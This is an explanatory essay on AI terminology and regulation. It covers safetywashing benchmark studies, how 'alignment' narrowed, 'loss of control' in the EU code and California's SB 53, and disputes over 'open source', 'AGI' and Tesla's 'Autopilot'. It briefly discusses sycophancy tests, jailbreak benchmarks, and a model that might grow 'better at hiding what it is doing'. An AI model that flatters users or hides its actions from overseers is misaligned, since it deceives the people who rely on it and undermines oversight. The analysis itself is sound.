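"Safetywashing" means presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. It is possible because many safety tests also measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely scores on safety tests correlate with general ability.

They gave 26 chat models a score for general ability, based on the main pattern in the models' results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then ranked the same models on tests of safety, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

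| Safety test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Progress on supervising AI more capable than people | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 62.1% |
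| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench was therefore at least as closely related to a test of ability as those tests were to each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined largely track general ability. A company could improve its scores on those tests by training a bigger model and advertise the improvement as safety work.

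The improvement still has value when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer to ask for advice, even if it is more accurate only because it is more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties will probably improve as models become more capable. They argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve or will make worse, such as sycophancy and knowledge of weapons.

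The correlations also show that people could use the safety label to mislead, but not how often they do. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies use the label to look responsible, that researchers use it to get grants, and that work by well-known safety researchers gets it automatically. They give few examples. In the clearest, Google DeepMind used part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, although the test's designers had meant that part only as a comparison. Results on that part had a 76.8% correlation with ability.

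Another problem is that tests with the same safety label often disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and analyzed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Tests of the same ability usually ranked the models similarly, but tests that shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal" often didn't. The scoring method was a better predictor of which tests would agree than the subject was. A score on one "bias" test therefore can't stand for all of them, though weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad, since "bias" may cover several different things.

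A wrong answer on BBQ, a test of bias in AI models, can come from either a stereotype or poor reasoning. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. If a model chooses John, its accuracy score doesn't show which of the two causes was responsible. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

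Tests of AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks, have similar weaknesses. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, and the test's main scoring formula would give it:

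(2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

That is a better score than five of the 21 real models got, although the program can't tell safe from unsafe at all.

Wang and colleagues also compared how 18 models ranked on three tests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognizing harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model could look safe because it can't do the tasks, which is the reverse of safetywashing.

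The relationship between safety and ability depends on which behavior a test measures. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure safety as refusal to answer harmful questions. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead measured how inclined models were to use dangerous capabilities, and found almost no correlation with general ability (about 0.10).

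Regulators have good reason not to require a "safety score" without naming the test, because a law that let companies choose their own tests would also let them choose what "safety" meant. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that current tests are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging whether a system is safe to use.

### How "alignment" narrowed

"Alignment" began as a name for a problem nobody had yet encountered. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, used the term "Friendly AI" for a machine that would be far more capable than people and reliably act for their benefit. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of the "control problem", which included confining a machine or limiting its abilities as well as giving it good goals. The same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for AI provably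 aligned with human values. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also adopted the term "alignment".

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower meaning of "alignment", under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition doesn't depend on whether the person wants something good, so a system that tried to help a burglar would be aligned with the burglar.

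Researchers could then test ideas about alignment on language models. In 2021 a team at Anthropic proposed that an aligned assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In January 2022 OpenAI announced that it had aligned its language models to follow instructions. It had asked people to rank the models' answers, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and then adjusted the language models to produce answers that the second model scored highly. The company used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

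Christiano and others who worried about advanced AI helped develop the training method, partly as a step toward controlling more capable systems. Companies then found that it also made a better product. By contrast, the scientists who took over the word "nanotechnology" had little interest in the machines of Drexler, who had popularized it.

Ren and colleagues report the objection that alignment to human preferences is "business alignment", because people rate answers on tasks such as summarizing, editing and writing code. Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena correlate with general capability, which supports the objection. People prefer capable assistants, so tests of their preferences largely measure capability.

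A company might say "This is our best-aligned model yet" after its raters preferred the new model's answers to the old one's 70% of the time and the new model gave fewer offensive replies. The sentence is true in the narrow sense of "aligned". A legislator may take it to mean that the model shares human values and would behave well in charge of a power grid, which the company hasn't tested. The model could be politer than its predecessor and also better at hiding what it is doing. The company could avoid the misunderstanding by reporting the 70% preference rate.

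### Does the double meaning show intent?

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) treats "alignment" as a case of strategic polysemy, arguing that the word suggests moral harmony between AI and human values in public debate, while developers usually measure something much narrower. LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

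The paper describes strategic polysemy in two ways that need different evidence. The first description requires a speaker who intends a word to have more than one meaning, either to convey different meanings to different audiences or to be able to deny one of them. In the later description, speakers need not intend to deceive, because the foreseeable effects of an ambiguous word and the rewards for using it are enough.

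If a company told investors that its model was aligned in the broad sense, then told a court that it had meant only user ratings, that might be evidence of intent. Internal messages about the choice of word would also help. LaCroix and colleagues give no such example for "alignment".

The history of "alignment" doesn't show an intent to mislead. Russell and Yudkowsky used the word for the broad problem, whereas "hallucination" was an everyday word that researchers borrowed and gave a narrow technical meaning. The narrow meaning of "alignment" came later, when researchers wanted something they could measure in existing models. Scientists often narrow terms this way, and a word can end up with two meanings without anyone planning it.

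The argument from foreseeable effects is stronger. A company that has seen people misunderstand "aligned" for years, and still uses it without explanation, bears some responsibility for further misunderstanding. But many technical words can be misunderstood, including a computer's "memory". LaCroix and colleagues answer this objection by holding researchers responsible only when the consequences are serious and avoidable.

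They don't measure whether the word "alignment" has serious consequences. Much of their evidence is headlines about other terms, and they don't test what officials or voters think "aligned" means. Hou and colleagues' finding that humanlike language barely changed readers' opinions about AI gives some reason to doubt that the word has serious consequences, though they didn't test "alignment". Researchers could show some lawmakers the sentence about the best-aligned model, show others the 70% result, and ask both groups what they would allow the model to do.

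LaCroix and colleagues also count "bias" as a glosslighting term, even though it doesn't flatter AI companies. They cite earlier work arguing that the word makes discrimination look like a technical fault and obscures both historical injustice and the treatment of the workers who prepare training data.

### Attempts to find a better word

People who worry mainly about extinction have tried several names that they hoped would be harder to dilute. One was "AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety", which was meant to signal an interest in future systems. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to an overview of the field that used "AGI safety" and "AI safety" interchangeably.

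In July 2023 OpenAI introduced the term "superalignment" for the problem of steering AI much smarter than people, and promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and the company dissolved the team, even though the term had kept its original meaning.

"AI-not-kill-everyoneism" is the bluntest attempt. Yudkowsky and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz helped spread versions of it. Like "killer robots", it is hard for companies to repurpose because none wants to attach it to a product. A company can call a chatbot "well aligned" because it doesn't insult people, but it could hardly use "AI-not-kill-everyoneism" to advertise that behavior.

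The name's bluntness also limits its use. It has remained mostly on blogs and social media, probably because an official who used it would sound flippant and would have to accept that AI might kill everyone. The name leaves out disasters that most people would survive. Drafters can also easily delete a distinctive name, as they deleted "molecular manufacturing" from the US nanotechnology bill.

LaCroix and colleagues prefer plainer descriptions to new names. They suggest describing alignment as how closely a model's outputs match the preferences of its developer or users, or calling a failure of alignment a software bug or design defect. "Design defect" could matter in court because, unlike "misalignment", it is an established idea in American product liability law. But "bug" suggests a faulty line of code that an engineer can find and fix, whereas a misaligned model may be doing what its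 training rewarded.

Plain descriptions can mislead too. LaCroix and colleagues would describe an AI's "scheming" as text a model produces under certain prompts or incentives. That is accurate, but when an agent has access to a bank account or a company's network, the text can be a command that moves money or deletes files. A legislator who heard only about "text" might underestimate what the system can do.

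### Which words carry legal duties?

Lawmakers have adopted the term "loss of control" more than any of these names. It refers to something that could happen, while "alignment" is a quality of the model that nobody can yet measure reliably.

| Text | Wording | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Issues of control "relating to alignment with human intent" | None |
| EU AI Act, recital 110 (2024) | The same phrase | None by itself, because recitals only help to interpret the law |
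| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | "Loss of control", with "misalignment" as a possible cause | Assess the risk, keep it acceptable and report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | "Loss of control" of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Report it to the state, normally within 15 days |

The EU's code has the most detailed duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding rules on systemic risk. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories whose models are classed as posing systemic risk must always examine this danger, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must develop scenarios, test the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

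"Misalignment" has a smaller role. The code lists it among the model tendencies that could lead to harm, so companies have to consider it, but no rule requires a model to be "aligned". A company that says its model is aligned in the narrow sense still has to examine whether people could lose control of it.

The AI Act also covers both catastrophe and other harms. Its definition of systemic risk includes large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives priority to four dangers that people concerned with catastrophe often discuss, but companies following it must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Someone who wanted European regulators to focus more on discrimination could therefore rely on the Act's list of harms without first winning an argument about what "safety" means.

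SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". Suppose a frontier model that operates warehouse machinery misreads an instruction and injures a worker before anyone can stop it. An AI researcher might call this a malfunction, because the model never resisted human control. The worker's lawyer might say nobody was in control of the model. If the developer didn't report the accident and the state sued, a judge would have to decide which meaning applied.

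## What do companies gain or lose by the words "open source", "AGI" and "Autopilot"?

Tesla gave up the name "Autopilot" in the United States after California ruled it misleading, but it paid no fine and never had to stop selling cars. Meta calls its Llama models "open source", yet their license doesn't qualify them for the lighter duties that the EU gives open-source models. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once let OpenAI withhold its newest technology by declaring that it had reached "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). A law or contract attaches consequences to each of these terms, so their effects are easier to trace than those of "AI safety" or "alignment".

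### What the EU gives an "open source" model

Open-source software comes with a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. An AI model is harder to classify, because a developer can publish the model's parameters while keeping the training code and data secret.

The EU's AI Act exempts a general-purpose model from three duties if its license lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. According to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, the developer must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use.

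| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
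| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption probably saves less work than it seems to, because a developer who has publicly explained a model's architecture and use has already written much of the documentation. The copyright and data duties remain because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about what the developer trained it on.

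The Act's open-source exemption excludes models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that the largest models do. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the threshold for that presumption. Unless Meta rebutted it, the model could not qualify for the exemption under any license.

Whether a smaller model counts as open source depends on its license. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains. A license must grant all four rights, which excludes licenses that allow only research or noncommercial use and those that restrict companies with more than a certain number of users. The developer also can't make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose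 AI models*.

### The dispute over Llama

Meta's license lets most people use Llama for free, even commercially, but a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released a version needs Meta's permission to use that version. This affects only a few of Meta's largest rivals. A start-up that passes 700 million users later can keep using the version it has.

Meta promoted Llama 4, released in April 2025, as open source. However, its license gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, so a developer in Berlin had no right to modify them.

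The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, had objected to Meta's use of "open source" since 2023. Its director, Stefano Maffulli, accused the company of "polluting" the term. In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition of open-source AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the parameters, the code used to train and run the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

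Llama does not meet that definition. Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that definitions written for software did not fit today's models. The second objection has some merit, but Llama's user limit would violate the older software definition too, because it also forbids discrimination against particular groups.

Other critics thought the OSI had asked for too little, because it didn't require developers to release the training data itself. Without the data, outsiders can't rebuild a model exactly or fully check what it learned from. The OSI answered that developers often can't legally share data such as medical records, so a stricter rule would exclude many useful systems.

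A model can qualify for the EU exemption without meeting the OSI's definition of open source. For example, a start-up could release a small model under a standard open-source license, describe its architecture and summarize its training data, but keep its training code secret. The model could qualify even if the start-up never advertised it as "open source", because the exemption depends on what the license allows.

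Meta benefits from the term "open source" mostly outside the Act. In a 2024 open letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented Llama as the open-source alternative to closed models and argued that open-source AI would be safer and spread power more widely. If developers and officials accept that description, Meta gains some of the trust that others earned for open-source software. But Llama was also free and capable, and nobody has measured how much of its popularity came from the name.

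### Who could declare AGI?

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI wanted such systems to benefit everyone, so its agreement gave Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

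The contract later seems to have included a financial test as well. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This test differs from the one in the charter, because a system could outperform most workers and still earn little if competitors sold something just as good.

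Under the clause, OpenAI could escape obligations by declaring AGI, while Microsoft could lose access to technology that its products depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called a company's claim to have reached an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking" when the company made that claim for itself.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which could previously trigger the clause alone, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. They also limited the effect of a declaration by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that Microsoft also gained the right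 to pursue AGI without OpenAI, which the earlier agreement had forbidden.

The companies did not publish a new definition. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged, according to a history of the clause by the software developer Simon Willison. Outsiders therefore knew that a panel would judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but not exactly what criteria it would use.

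Two months later, another amendment removed most of the remaining consequences. OpenAI (2026) announced it on April 27 as a way to simplify the partnership and make it more predictable.

| Term of the agreement | October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | Mainly on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
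| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |

OpenAI gave up a possible early end to its payments in exchange for a limit on them and the freedom to sell on other clouds without first convincing a panel. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, so it could use that freedom immediately.

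In September 2026, OpenAI's president said that its Astra model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Under OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft, a similar statement from OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to the model. Under the revised agreement, the remark did not put Microsoft's main rights or income at risk. If the rule on research methods is still in force, however, a verified declaration of AGI could end Microsoft's access to those methods a few years early.

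### California's case against "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are Level 2 systems on the scale engineers use for driving automation. They can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Under California law, a car counts as autonomous only at Level 3 or above.

Since January 2023, California law has also restricted what companies can call Level 2 features. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* forbids manufacturers and dealers to use a name that would lead "a reasonable person to believe" that the feature makes the car autonomous, or that implies any other ability the feature lacks. Legislators wrote the law partly because of Tesla's names, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

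The names therefore helped to produce a law, but California could act against Tesla without it. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began investigating in May 2021 and brought its case in July 2022 under older laws against misleading advertising. It later added the naming law to its arguments. In its filing, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022), the department objected to both names and to statements on Tesla's website, including one that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had also published disclaimers telling drivers to supervise the car, but the department argued that these contradicted the names and did not make them lawful.

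Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and implicitly approved them, and that the advertising rules restricted its freedom of speech (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023)). It also argued that no reasonable person would think "Full Self-Driving" meant the car could fully drive itself.

An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge found "Full Self-Driving" "unambiguously false" but "Autopilot" ambiguous, since Tesla could say that it referred to an aircraft's autopilot, which still needs a pilot. But the judge placed "Autopilot" in a tradition of using ambiguity to mislead customers while keeping "some level of deniability", which is very close to strategic polysemy.

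The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California. In December the DMV accepted the judge's findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales.

Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In January 2026 it discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada, and on February 17 the California DMV announced that the company had done enough to avoid suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Discontinuing Autopilot went further than the DMV had required. It may also have suited Tesla, which could now direct customers to Full Self-Driving, for which it charges $99 a month.

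Oddly, Tesla dropped "Autopilot", which the judge had found merely ambiguous, but kept most of "Full Self-Driving Capability", which he had found false, and added the word "Supervised", which contradicts it. The DMV accepted this one-word disclaimer inside the name, although it had said that disclaimers elsewhere on the website could not correct a misleading name.

Tesla is still contesting the ruling. It sued the DMV on February 13, four days before the department cleared the company, arguing that the DMV never proved that the names confused consumers (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). The judge had held that the department did not need to show that anyone was deceived (*Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*).

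### Do the names change what drivers believe?

There is good evidence that the name "Autopilot" misled people. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, surveyed 2,005 American drivers by telephone about the names of five Level 2 systems. Interviewers asked each driver about two of the names, chosen at random, without mentioning the brands or describing the systems, so about 800 people judged each name.

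In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 48% of the drivers asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. At most 33% thought so for "Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" or "ProPilot Assist". The full study, *What's in a name*, found that "Autopilot" made people more likely than any other name did to call each of the behaviors studied safe. The other names differed less from one another.

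A gap of at least 15 points is large for a test that varied only the name, and its question is close to the one in California's law. Drivers also got the comparison between Super Cruise and Autopilot backward. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving on certain roads, while Tesla told Autopilot users to keep their hands on the wheel.

However, by 2018 Autopilot had been in the news for years, both for its abilities and for fatal crashes, and many respondents must have recognized the name even without the word "Tesla". Some of the gap may therefore reflect Tesla's reputation and marketing. Tesla objected that the survey did not represent its owners or people with experience of Autopilot, and told Digital Trends that anyone who opposed that name should presumably oppose "automobile" too. The first objection is fair about owners, but advertising law also protects people who haven't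 bought the car yet.

An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety used invented names to avoid the influence of reputation. Ninety people learned about the same real system and then drove a car equipped with it. Half knew it as "AutonoDrive" and half as "DriveAssist". The Roanoke Star's *New Research Indicates Marketing of Driver Assist Technologies May Be Misleading* (2020) reports that 42% of the AutonoDrive group (about 19 people) later said the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group (about 5 people).

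The AutonoDrive group was also more likely to overestimate what the system would do. But its training had stressed convenience and capability, while the DriveAssist training had stressed limitations and the driver's responsibility. The experiment therefore tested the combined effect of the name and the training's emphasis. This is closer to real marketing than a test of names alone, since ambitious names usually come with ambitious claims.

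Neither study shows that a name causes crashes. The IIHS asked people by telephone what they thought was safe, and someone who says hands-free driving is safe may still hold the wheel on a highway. A stronger test would keep the car and instructions the same, change the system's name, and record how often drivers looked away from the road.

### Who polices each word?

The people who decide what these words mean have very different powers.

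| Word | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Open source", in general use | The OSI, for anyone who accepts its definition | Criticize a company publicly |
| "Open source", under the AI Act | The European Commission, subject to the EU's courts | Enforce the full duties and fine the developer |
| "AGI", in OpenAI's contract | OpenAI's board at first, then OpenAI and an expert panel | End rights that last only until AGI |
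| "Autopilot", in California | The DMV, subject to the state's courts | Suspend the company's licenses |

The Open Source Initiative has the least power because it doesn't own a trademark on "open source". It can refuse to approve Llama's license, but it can't make Meta stop using the term. The European Commission could deny Meta the AI Act's open-source exemption, but its guidelines only interpret the Act and don't forbid Meta to call Llama open source elsewhere.

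California's rule is unusual because it applies to the name itself, so Tesla could comply without changing its cars. Meta, by contrast, would have to rewrite its license to qualify as open source.

Tesla's customers have had more trouble in court than the DMV. California buyers sued over Tesla's claims about self-driving, including a statement on its website that its cars had the hardware they would need for it. A federal judge let thousands of them sue together, but an appeals court reversed that in October 2026 because they couldn't show that every buyer had seen the statement (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider. The DMV could act on the advertisement alone, but its judge declined to order repayment to customers because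 the case had not established how much they lost.

Regulators who approve products can also influence a name without banning it. Dutch officials approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 but stated that a car with the system "is not self-driving". In October Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites while seeking approval in other countries, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Its American website still used the old name.
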